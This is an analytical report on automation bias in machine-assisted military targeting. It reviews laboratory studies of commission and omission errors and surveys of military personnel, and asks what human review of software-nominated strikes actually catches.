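# Errors of commission and omission in machine-assisted targeting, and which of them human review catches

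## What are the two errors, and where do they arise in a strike decision?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing other available information. Researchers studied it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s and have since looked for it among doctors, drivers and soldiers. In warfare it concerns decision-support systems, which fuse intelligence and nominate or rank targets for people to decide on. A person using such a system can make two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, for instance by approving a strike on a bakery labelled "weapons store". An error of omission is overlooking something the software did not flag, such as a family in the building next door.

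The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who did much of the early work on automation bias, described it as a shortcut in which people rely on automated cues instead of searching and thinking vigilantly. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on their research, defines the two errors that follow from it. People make an omission error when they overlook a problem "because an automated aid fails to detect it". They make a commission error when they act on a machine's instruction or alert "at the expense of verifying it against other available information", or when they act on it although other sources contradict it. Commission errors therefore include both acting without checking and checking but following the machine anyway.

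A cue here means any positive output of a system, such as a target label, an alert or a recommendation. Silence is the absence of a cue. It is ambiguous because the system may have searched a building and found nothing, or may never have searched it.

Complacency and automation bias are distinct, though writers often treat them as one. In human-factors research, complacency means paying too little attention to a system because it seems to be working well. Automation bias describes a judgement in which the machine's output replaced other evidence. The two overlap heavily for omission errors, since a person who has stopped monitoring will tend to miss whatever the system misses. They overlap less for commission errors, because an analyst can watch a screen with full attention, see contrary evidence and still follow the label. Skitka used "complacency" more loosely, for a general slackness that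 people might show with or without a machine. To rule that out as an explanation, Skitka compared people with and without an aid on the same events.

Others describe both errors as "over-reliance". *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Alberdi (2009) objects to that vocabulary because it partly assumes the cause of an error in advance. It leads people to prescribe more training or a new procedure, which leave some of the causes untouched. The objection seems right for targeting too. "Commission" and "omission" work better as descriptions of what happened, leaving open whether the person was careless or had no other information to look at.

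### One strike, stage by stage

US and NATO forces plan strikes in a cycle. A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff divides it into six phases, which are the commander's objectives, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, the mission and assessment. For targets that turn up during operations, Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) doctrine uses a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. NATO (2016) uses the same steps but adds "exploit" before "assess". This report calls the steps finding, identifying, nominating, estimating civilian harm, approving, striking and assessing.

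*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the monitoring group Airwars published with the AI Now Institute, follows one fictional strike through a similar sequence. It is useful because it details who receives each output, but it is meant as a warning, so it is not evidence of how often things go wrong.

**Finding.** An army is watching a town in enemy territory. Within a month, algorithms that compare satellite images flag twelve sites of unusual activity, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army then draws a digital boundary round the centre and tracks every phone that crosses it, with dozens of crossings a day. At this stage the system issues alerts about these sites and phones, but none about the rest of the town or anyone at the centre who has no phone.

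An alert appears for a new phone. Software intercepts a text message and produces a translation containing the words "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. The system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man, Christo, and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, exactly the threshold for classing someone as a member of the opposing army. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, which includes social media posts, six calls to members of that army and three trips near one of its bases. The analyst skips part of it and confirms the score. Real doctrine formally requires positive identification at about this point, meaning an adequately certain finding that the target is what the attacker takes it to be. In a reservation to NATO's text, Italy placed the requirement in the "fix" step for fast-moving cases.

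**Nominating.** A nomination is a site or person that the system or staff put forward as a target. In the U.S. Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology*, nomination comes first, followed by vetting, validation, listing and prioritization. Airwars' fictional system generates an intelligence report on Christo for unit command. Such a report, with its images and labels, is the evidence package, which is all the reviewer sees for this nomination. Command signs off quickly and sends a surveillance drone. The drone's software identifies three trucks, large boxes and four people, and classes the people as military-aged males based on their size and gait. The analyst concludes that the boxes hold materiel linked to recent attacks, and an urgent recommendation to strike is sent up the chain of command.

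Nearly every cue leading up to that recommendation concerns whether Christo and the trucks are hostile, and none indicates how many people uninvolved in the war are in or near the building.

A collateral damage estimate is a calculation, made before a strike, of the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction they have since replaced, has five levels of analysis, and the fifth uses population density tables to estimate casualties. Software can supply much of the input, including the tables, the reach of the weapon's effects, and the no-strike list, a database of protected places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. A density table gives a typical number of people for a kind of place, but doesn't record whether anyone has been seen there. If nobody has entered a school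 in the database, checking the list will give no warning about it.

The 2015 edition also reworded the first question for the collateral damage estimation (CDE) analyst, because positive identification "is not primarily the responsibility of the CDE analyst". The analyst therefore relies largely on someone else's identification of the building. If a school is mislabeled "barracks", the analyst may carefully estimate the harm from striking a barracks instead of a school.

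In human-in-the-loop review, a person must approve or reject each nomination before a strike. By then the file holds a label, a score, a translated phrase and a number, and software produced most of them or shaped the human judgements behind them.

During the strike, the system can keep tracking the trucks and labelling what the drone's camera sees. If a passer-by enters the frame, the system may or may not label them.

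To assess a strike, software can compare images from before and after it and list burnt trucks and collapsed roofs. Images taken from above do not show people under a collapsed roof. If nobody looks for them, a family the system missed before the strike will also be missing from the record of it.

### Output against truth

"Is this a military target?" and "Are civilians present?" need separate tables, because a system may determine one well and have no means of determining the other. The examples are still set in the fictional town, and their facts are hypothetical.

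Is this a military target?

| Machine output | It is | It is not |
|---|---|---|
| Cue: "military target" | Correct cue. The software flags the community centre, and the boxes hold rockets. | False alarm. The software flags the centre, and the boxes hold donated food. |
| Silence | Miss. A launcher stands in a barn two streets away, and no alert appears. | Correct silence. The bakery goes unflagged, and it is a bakery. |

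Are civilians present?

| Machine output | They are | They are not |
|---|---|---|
| Cue: "civilians present" | Correct cue. A label marks three children at the back door. | False alarm. A label marks two soldiers in work clothes as civilians. |
| Cue: "no civilians detected" | Miss that reaches the reviewer as a wrong cue. A family is sheltering in the basement. | Correct cue. Only fighters are inside. |
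| Silence: the field is blank | Miss. A class meets in a back room, and none of the pupils has a phone. | Correct silence. Only fighters are inside. |

Both tables apply to the same strike, so one evidence package can contain a false alarm about the centre and a miss about the class in its back room.

False alarms and misses are the machine's errors. The human error is separate and occurs when a person fails to catch one of them. In one experiment, Skitka designed a computerised aid to miss six events out of a hundred and to give a wrong instruction on six occasions. Participants made an omission error only if they did not respond at all to an unreported event. Skitka did not count pressing the wrong button, because any response showed awareness of the event. Participants made a commission error if they carried out a wrong instruction.

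Kahn and colleagues describe two false alarms in Iraq in 2003, when US Patriot air-defence batteries misclassified coalition aircraft and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the battery was in a semi-automatic mode that left the decision to fire to a person, and that person approved firing on the mislabelled aircraft.

Commission errors are easier to identify in the laboratory than in war. Skitka's participants had gauges and a map on the same screen, and they knew that these were always right. A strike analyst seldom has anything like that. The definition of a commission error assumes that other information was available, but the analyst in Airwars' story who believed the translated message had none in those three minutes. However, the translator existed, and the army could have waited. It is probably most sensible to attribute the error to the staff as a whole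 whenever someone could have obtained the information before the strike, even if the individual at the screen could not.

### What counts as an omission

An omission error in a cockpit often results in inaction, as when a warning light fails to come on and the pilot carries on. In a strike it can result in an attack. A reviewer who fails to notice the class in the back room, because the field that should have recorded it was blank, has made an omission error and goes on to approve the attack. Holding fire because someone noticed the pupils would not be an error. Omission errors can also end with nobody firing, as when no one spots the launcher in the barn, and a commission error can end with a commander holding fire because of a false civilian label.

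The terms compliance and reliance, from research on alarms, can mislead in the same way. Compliance is acting when the machine gives a cue, and reliance is not acting when it gives none. When the cue warns of civilians, the action is to pause or look again, so relying on the system when it gives no cue means the strike goes ahead.

To a hurried reviewer, "No civilians detected" and a blank field both seem to show an empty building. But the first is a cue that makes a positive claim, so wrongly following it is a commission error, even though the claim is about an absence. In one of Skitka's scenarios, a driver's gauges show a hot engine and an oil problem, but the car's computer reports no problem, even after the driver presses a button to have it check every engine function. A driver who trusts the computer and keeps going has followed a wrong cue by not stopping. Skitka used the scenario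 to study commission errors, though it also resembles an omission because the driver fails to respond to a problem the computer missed. There is also a practical reason to treat it as a commission error, since a reviewer can question an explicit claim by asking which sensor produced it, when, and how well it could see the basement. A blank field gives the reviewer nothing to question, so only someone who already wonders about civilians will ask whether any search took place.

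A form's design can blur the line between a cue and the absence of one. If it prints "0" in the civilian box whenever nobody has entered a figure, the reviewer sees a claim that no civilians are present, even though no search supports it. This report therefore counts the "0" as a cue.

Errors can also occur when the machine is right and people do not take in what it shows. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with nearly 300 people on board, after its crew mistook it for an Iranian fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a military aircraft that was descending. This was neither an omission error, because the system gave the correct information, nor a commission error, because the crew did not follow a wrong cue. Kahn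 and colleagues treat it as a bias against automation and point out that the Navy taught its crews to be sceptical of the system. More distrust of the display, the usual remedy for automation bias, would probably not have saved the airliner.

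## How were the two errors first measured?

To count either error, researchers need events for which they already know the right response. They can create these in a flight simulator, where they decide when an engine is damaged, what the computer displays about it and what the gauges show. In a small 1992 study, Mosier and two colleagues had crews in a NASA simulator deal with two damaged engines. An electronic checklist that drew on the aircraft's sensors suggested shutting down engine 1, although the ordinary engine readings showed that engine 2 was in worse condition. French and Lindsay (2022) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* that three-quarters of the crews with the electronic checklist shut down engine 1, compared with one-quarter of the crews with a paper checklist.

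That study measured what crews did with a wrong cue, but not what they overlooked when the computer displayed nothing. Skitka used a simpler task to measure those omissions.

### A hundred events, with and without an aid

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with the symbol for their own aircraft, a continuous task that took most of their attention. At the same time, a map showed the aircraft passing red and blue triangles, and at each triangle they had to press the matching button, as if radioing a control tower. They also watched a set of gauges. When one entered its red zone, they had ten seconds to press its button before the gauge returned to normal, and when three went red together they had to press a reset button. The eight flights contained 100 events: 22 triangles, 22 triple-gauge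 alarms and 56 single-gauge alarms.

Half the students had an automated aid in a corner of the screen, which announced events and told them what to press. Skitka designed the aid to miss six events, two of each type, and to give a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that it could fail in both ways and that their other instruments could not. The other half handled the same events with no aid.

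Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it overlooked 0.18 (3%). Both groups faced the same events on the same gauges, so general inattention among the undergraduates can't explain the gap.

The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, or 65%. Only one of the 39 students in this analysis followed none of them. Nine followed all six, and another nine followed five.

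Even so, the aid improved the students' total scores. The table breaks the totals down by what the aid did. Skitka reports most of these figures, and the rest follow by subtraction.

| What the aid did | Events | Average score with the aid | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Displayed nothing | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | 6.01 |
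| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, students gained about eleven points on the events it handled correctly. They lost a little over two points where it displayed nothing and almost four where its instruction was wrong, for a net gain of five.

The 6.01 exceeds the maximum score of six because of rounding. Students lost a point on these events only by doing what the aid wrongly told them to do, so students with no aid probably received full marks automatically. They got about 82% of the ordinary events right, so a stricter count would probably have given them about five of these six and made the aid look slightly better. The scores on the unannounced events are also generous, since even a wrong button press counted as noticing.

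Someone who followed the aid every time and ignored the gauges would have scored 88 out of 100. The students, who had both the aid and perfectly accurate gauges, scored 88.67. They caught between five and six of the aid's twelve errors but responded wrongly to about five of its correct announcements, so their checking added less than one point.

If the same rates held for a worse aid, the benefit would disappear once the aid failed on about 20 events in 100, half through missing alerts and half through wrong instructions. The real threshold is probably higher, because people tend to watch an unreliable aid more closely. The calculation also weights every event equally, which is more reasonable for practice gauges than for buildings on a target list.

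The table shows that unaided students did far better on the events where the aid failed, while aided students did better over all 100 events. Two accounts of these results therefore seem to conflict, though both are true. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the journal version, states in its abstract that participants without automation outperformed those with a very reliable but imperfect aid. In the NASA report, Skitka concludes that the aid led to better overall performance.

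### 65% or 59%?

The NASA report contains an error in its figures for the six unannounced events. Skitka gives accuracy as 97% for the unaided students and 65% for the aided students. But the aided students overlooked an average of 2.44 events, which means they noticed 3.56 of the six, or 59%.

The total score confirms the lower figure, 59%. Adding 83.03, 3.56 and 2.08 gives 88.67, exactly the total Skitka reports, whereas 65% accuracy on the unannounced events would have given about 89.0. The 65% almost certainly came from the commission results, where it is an error rate (3.92 out of six). Accounts of the journal article have the right numbers. French and Lindsay quote 59% against 97%, and Aviation Today gives the same result as errors: students with the aid missed 41%, and those without it missed 3%.

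### What the students thought of the aid

The students' questionnaire answers only partly support the usual explanation for results like these, which is that people trust automation too much. French and Lindsay attribute the lapses to people's increased trust in automated systems. On average, the students guessed that the aid had announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct. Skitka put the true figure at 94% for both, so the students underrated the aid even though they followed most of its wrong instructions.

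Differences between students do fit the trust explanation. The more often students thought the aid gave wrong instructions, the fewer errors of both kinds they made. Skitka concludes the opposite, that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. But Skitka appears to have misread the report's own table, which lists estimates of how often the aid failed.

The strongest correlations were between errors and students' agreement that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map (0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors). Students answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just noticed themselves doing. The aid did not make the work feel easier or improve their tracking with the joystick.

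### Why commission errors have no control group

Skitka could compare omissions with and without the aid, because a gauge goes into the red whether or not a computer announces it. Commission errors don't allow that comparison, because a student without an aid cannot follow its wrong instruction. The 65% is therefore how often aided students followed bad instructions, with no unaided rate to subtract from it. Some of those button presses may have been slips that would have happened anyway. Others may have come from a preference for doing something over doing nothing, which Skitka later tested with written scenarios.

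The 1992 engine study partly avoids the problem, because crews with a paper checklist could also shut down the wrong engine, and a quarter of them did. No machine had suggested the shutdown, so this was not a commission error, but it gives a baseline for the same wrong action. By that comparison, the electronic checklist accounts for about 50 of the 75 percentage points, though the study was small and the estimate is rough.

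An army could run the same comparison on targets. It would show analysts a set of buildings, give half the analysts the software's labels, and count how many in each group nominate the bakery. The difference between the groups would show how much harm the wrong label did. Counting the wrong labels that analysts accepted would not show this, because some analysts might have nominated the bakery without the label.

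### A second person, an order to check and a warning

In Study 2, Skitka looked for ways to reduce both errors. The participants were 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in two-person crews. They used the same simulator but flew half as many flights. In each crew, the pilot handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring the gauges and map, and worked through up to 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

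Each crew received one of three kinds of training. Skitka told some that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told others that they must. A third group were told to verify everything and were also taught what omission and commission errors are, how they happen and how to prevent them. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

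On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors out of six. Neither a second crew member nor any of the training or prompts made a significant difference to that number. They made 3.25 commission errors out of six, and here only the training mattered:

| Training | Average commission errors (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Told they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told they must verify | 3.31 |
| Told about both errors and ordered to verify | 2.59 |

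Training that named the errors cut commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary training, but crews who had it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The published version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), also reports that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and that teams did no better than people working alone.

Skitka does not report separate averages for crews and individuals, but the overall spread of scores allows a rough calculation. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of about one error out of six, but a poor chance of detecting a difference of half an error. A second person might therefore help a little without the study detecting it.

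The study's results make it unlikely that two people watch independently. If someone working alone misses 31% of unannounced events (1.85 out of six), two people watching independently would both miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or about 0.6 events out of six. Skitka would very probably have detected a drop that large. The co-pilot's arithmetic may partly explain the absence of such a drop, but a second reviewer on an army staff usually has other work too. In a parallel experiment at NASA Ames, professional pilots flew in pairs and automation bias persisted, though that experiment had no solo pilots for comparison.

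The same doubt applies to the unequal effect of training. If the warning had also cut omissions by a third, the average would have fallen by about 0.6 events, and an experiment with some 32 crews in each training group could easily have missed a drop that small. So there is reasonably good evidence that naming the errors reduces commission, but its effect on omission is less certain than the summary "commission, but not omission" suggests.

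A real difference is still plausible, because a wrong instruction appears at a particular moment, and a student who remembers the warning can glance at one gauge before pressing the button. An unannounced event has no such cue, so to catch it the student has to keep scanning every gauge and the map for the whole flight while steering with a joystick. Skitka's warning told students to do this, but it had no measurable effect. The "Verify" prompt could hardly have helped with omissions, because it appeared beside the aid's instructions, and the aid gave no instruction when it missed an event.

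### Professional pilots

Students with ten minutes of practice may be poor stand-ins for trained operators, so in a study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tested professional pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the system that monitors the engines and alerts the crew falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire.

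Aviation Today reports that "virtually all" of the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other indications, leaving the engine running would be safer. By their own answers, shutting it down was the riskier choice, so it can't be excused as caution. Because they already knew the rule, training that only repeated it would probably not have changed much.

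This result concerns one false alarm, with no comparison group. It does count against the idea that commission errors are a beginner's problem.

When describing their decisions, some pilots also tended to recall cues that would be expected in such an emergency but had not been present. If an army relies on analysts' memories to reconstruct a mistaken strike, an analyst could likewise sincerely report a confirming image that never existed. Logs of what was on the screen would be better evidence.

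The researchers had also made some pilots formally accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not anyone had told them they were, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same finding in its experiments on students and commercial pilots. Careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so the result does not show that an organisation can reduce errors by telling people they are responsible. Requiring an officer to sign a strike approval might reduce errors no more than formal accountability did in the simulator.

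### From gauges to buildings

French and Lindsay apply the student results to war. They expect AI systems to lead soldiers to trust a machine's judgements over their own and their peers', and they cite the 1988 Vincennes shootdown as a military example, writing that the Aegis system misidentified the airliner as a fighter. Kahn and colleagues instead attribute the mistake to the crew. If they are right, the shootdown is not an example of people following a wrong machine cue, and the case for applying the laboratory results to combat has to rest on other incidents.

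French and Lindsay's general warning still seems sound, but the percentages probably don't carry over to targeting. Unaided students missed only 3% of the unannounced events because every event appeared on an accurate gauge in front of them. An analyst working without software has no such gauge for civilians in a basement and might overlook most of them. A system that detects some of their phones could reduce omissions overall, even if analysts then stopped looking for anyone else. The student experiment supports a narrower claim, that when information is visible and people would normally look for it, an aid that usually announces it makes them look less.

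Because the simulator was artificial, the rate of commission errors could be higher or lower in real targeting. An analyst who doubts a "weapons store" label usually has to check it against something like a grainy image or last month's report rather than an infallible gauge, which should make the label harder to reject. But the analyst may also have minutes instead of seconds, colleagues to ask and the knowledge that a mistake will kill people. The simulator results can't show which of these differences matters more. The pilots' behaviour is a reason not to rely on expertise alone.

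The 65% is the share of wrong instructions that students followed, and Skitka had fixed the number of wrong instructions at six. If an army's analysts accepted wrong labels at the same rate, they might make very few commission errors or a great many, depending on how often their software mislabeled buildings.

Most of the experiments varied what the user knew or how many users there were. Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to the user, the design of the system and the organisation, but the student studies barely tested the organisation's influence. For example, no students had a quota of gauges to clear by a set time.

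The crew experiment may even have been a favourable test for a second reviewer. Both students could see the gauges and the map, so the co-pilot always had a chance to notice what the aid had missed. In a chain of approval like the one in Airwars' fictional strike, the officer who signs off works from the evidence package. If the analyst never looked for people in the building next door, the officer has no independent source that would show them.

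## Why do people act on a wrong cue?

An analyst might approve a strike on a bakery that software has labelled "weapons store", even though the file also holds a photograph of people queuing for bread. Skitka calls this "short-circuited" analysis if the analyst never opened the photograph, discounting if the analyst opened it but trusted the label more, and action bias if the photograph left the analyst undecided and striking seemed better than doing nothing.

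The possible explanations call for different remedies. If analysts don't look at the photograph, an army can put it right beside the label. That would do little for analysts who look but discount what they see, who need to know how often the labels are wrong. If analysts prefer action, the army can change how it presents the choice between striking and waiting.

The simulator experiments could not separate these explanations because Skitka recorded which buttons students pressed but not what they looked at. Also, the aid's instructions always called for action, while the gauges usually indicated that none was needed.

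### The computer against the gauges

Skitka then ran three studies with written scenarios that gave students both sides of the evidence. In one, 70 students imagined they were pilots who hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends turning it off, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student chose which engine to turn off 18 times. Each time, Skitka stated how often the computer and the gauges were correct (90%, 80% or 50%) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

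The students did not favour the computer over the gauges, which is evidence against the idea that people discount information that contradicts a computer. Skitka scored each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges, and the average was 0.01. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable and showed no clear preference when the two were equally reliable. The distance to the airport made no difference.

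The most common individual scores, however, were +0.33 and −0.33. Skitka concludes that some people systematically prefer computers while others prefer gauges, but the scores may have a milder explanation. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 choices, the gauges in another six, and the two were equally reliable in the rest. A student who always followed the more reliable source would score exactly 0.33 by choosing the computer in every tie, or −0.33 by choosing the gauges. So the typical student may have used the stated percentages sensibly and fallen back on a habit only when the percentages were equal.

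In the two other studies, Skitka varied whether the computer or the gauges indicated a problem. Sixty-nine students imagined driving home at night. For half, the car's computer recommended stopping because the engine was overheating, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed overheating and the computer reported no problem. Another 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear power plant where either the computer or the gauges indicated that the reactor was overheating. Shutting it down could cut off electricity to thousands of homes for hours.

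The averages were again close to zero, at −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor, because two strong and opposite tendencies canceled out. Students favored the computer when it called for action and the gauges when they did. In the reactor study, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one. This means that students followed the computer in 68% of choices when it recommended shutting down, but in only 31% when it reported that all was well. In both cases, they shut the reactor down about two-thirds of the time.

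The harm each mistake could cause also affected people's choices. Drivers in a safe neighbourhood tended to stop the car even when the source reporting trouble was the less reliable one. In a dangerous neighbourhood, where stopping was itself risky, this tendency disappeared. Reactor supervisors preferred a shutdown more strongly when failing to act could release radioactivity.

Skitka treats this preference for action as a bias, but it seems partly reasonable. Suppose the computer reports overheating and is right 80% of the time, while the gauges show nothing wrong and are right 90% of the time. If the chance that the reactor was overheating was 50% beforehand, and the two sources err independently, it is now about 31%. Most people would accept a few hours without electricity to avoid a 31% chance of a radioactive release.

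A commander who believes that a launcher will fire on friendly troops tonight is in a similar position to the reactor supervisor, and might approve a strike on a doubtful label. Another commander, thinking about the families next door, might reject the same label. An army can affect how readily its commanders approve such strikes without changing its software, for instance by blaming officers for every launcher that escapes and rarely asking about mistaken strikes.

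Skitka concludes that the simulator students probably failed to check their gauges, because students shown the conflicting evidence in the scenarios did not discount it. This argument by elimination depends on the two situations being alike, but the scenarios had no joystick and no ten-second limit. They also stated how reliable each source was, which target analysts seldom know.

In the crew experiment, ordering students to verify did not significantly reduce commission errors, which suggests that failure to check is not the whole explanation. The students may have ignored the order, or some may have glanced at a gauge without taking in what it showed. The professional pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared may have done something similar.

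### An uneven standard of proof

People can also check a machine's cue and still wrongly act on it, because they demand more evidence to contradict a machine than to agree with it. Designers often give users access to the raw data so that they can verify an alarm. In *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, Günzler and Manzey describe evidence that people with such access will comply with an alarm while a little uncertainty remains, but are less willing to contradict it at the same level of uncertainty.

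Suppose two analysts have the same three aerial photographs of the bakery and are equally good at reading them. Each photograph has a 40% chance of seeming to show a weapons store. If one analyst goes by the majority, they would accept the wrong label about 35% of the time. If the other accepts the label when even one photograph seems to fit, they would accept it about 78% of the time.

Günzler and Manzey ask whether the unevenness comes from how people see the risks or from a general tendency to go along with alarms. If perceived risk explains it, the standard should change with the stakes, as it did in the reactor and car scenarios. A general tendency would be more worrying for targeting, because it would persist even when acting on a false alarm could kill civilians.

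Checking a reliable system also rarely turns up an error. A student who checked every instruction in Skitka's first experiment would have found six errors in 94 checks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016) that reported more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has opened 50 photographs that all supported the label may reasonably expect the next to support it too. Skipping that check saves time and only rarely leads to a strike on the wrong target.

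Seeing a machine fail doesn't necessarily make people check its claims. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process control system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the aid miss faults, while others only heard that it might fail. Those who had seen misses later made fewer omission errors, but they accepted wrong diagnoses as often as the others. With so few participants, the study could easily have failed to detect a modest improvement. Still, the result makes sense, because people learn from a missed fault not to rely on the aid's silence, but they learn little about whether its diagnoses are reliable. An analyst who learns that the software overlooked a launcher may search more widely but still accept its labels.

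Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, supplies the baseline for commission errors that Skitka's simulator lacked. People looked for potential conflicts between aircraft in an air traffic control task, with or without an aid. They were more accurate with the aid than without it when it was right, and made more errors when it was wrong. So people made some errors under wrong advice that they would not have made alone.

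### Asking soldiers and cadets

Several experiments have given people advice from software in military settings, and the results seem to contradict the idea that people defer to machines. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents tried to identify an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how much testing or training the adviser was said to have had.

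Reliance on the algorithm depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI, how competent the adviser was said to be, and how much people knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. An army that gives analysts a single introductory course on AI might therefore make some of them more likely to over-rely on it, though the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

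Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin then gave the same exercise to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, offering a small course bonus, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared them with 702 earlier respondents of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to both over-reliance and premature distrust, and the researchers describe their trust in algorithms as better calibrated.

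The researchers suggest that military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were at one American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. The cadets also answered almost two years or more after the public did, and AI tools had become much more familiar in the meantime. Still, the result weakens the 2023 study's argument for surveying the public, which was that people who identify aircraft for a living would not respond differently.

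Both surveys asked people to identify the aircraft before they saw any advice. This is a good way to measure how far advice moves a judgement, but it removes the most likely cause of the simulator errors, which is failing to look at the evidence first. Analysts who review machine nominations usually see the label first and may never form a view of their own. The surveys therefore probably understate how often such analysts would follow a wrong cue.

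*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to real targeting. According to its abstract, reproduced in the security researcher Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", a tendency to reject a machine's advice, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and, in the researchers' view, led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

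*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what is almost certainly the same research, which Shereshevsky carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. The gap was widest when expected collateral damage was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. The team's earlier research plan, University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, had left open whether officers would defer more to AI or to human analysts.

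According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. A comment is weak evidence, but the finding would be unsurprising. If it is true, reviewers may approve a wrong label for reasons unrelated to the software.

### Over-trust or aversion?

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments measure different things. Shereshevsky and colleagues compared approvals of strikes based on software with approvals of strikes based on human intelligence. Skitka counted how often students followed wrong instructions. A group of officers can approve software-based strikes less often and still make many commission errors when the software is wrong.

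Suppose officers approve 80% of the strikes that human analysts propose and 60% of those that software proposes, and in each case approve wrong proposals as often as right ones. These officers are averse to the software, but they still approve 60% of its wrong proposals, close to the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed. To learn whether aversion protects a bakery proposed by mistake, researchers need to compare approval rates for correct and incorrect proposals.

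The same comparison would show whether explanations help. Extra detail improves judgement if it leads people to approve more correct nominations and fewer wrong ones. If they approve more of both, the gap between software and human analysts still closes, but more wrong strikes go ahead. The abstract's phrase "more thoughtful evaluations" suggests the first outcome, but the gap could have disappeared in either case.

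Working conditions probably matter as well. The personnel in *Black Box Warfare* knew that they were taking part in a study and that nobody would die if they were wrong. By contrast, *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) covers actual Israeli targeting. It repeats the testimony of an officer who used Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected members of armed groups. The officer described spending about 20 seconds on a proposed target and having "zero added value as a human". The Israeli military disputed the investigation that published this testimony. The military describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and maintains that inclusion does not by itself make anyone a lawful target.

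Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They believe the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. If so, commanders' decisions explain some commission errors. A commander who accepts moderately confident identifications accepts in advance that some will be wrong, and an analyst can follow that rule without particularly trusting the machine. Testing analysts for automation bias would then miss the commander's choice of confidence threshold, which mattered most.

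Officers who grow more averse to software as expected collateral damage rises resemble Skitka's drivers, who became less eager to stop the car once stopping was dangerous. This caution would be useful in targeting, but it depends on the estimate of civilian harm. If software has labelled a bakery "weapons store" and no one has recorded the family upstairs, the estimate will be low, and the reviewer will see an ordinary strike with little at stake. Officers are therefore most sceptical of software when someone has already noticed the civilians.

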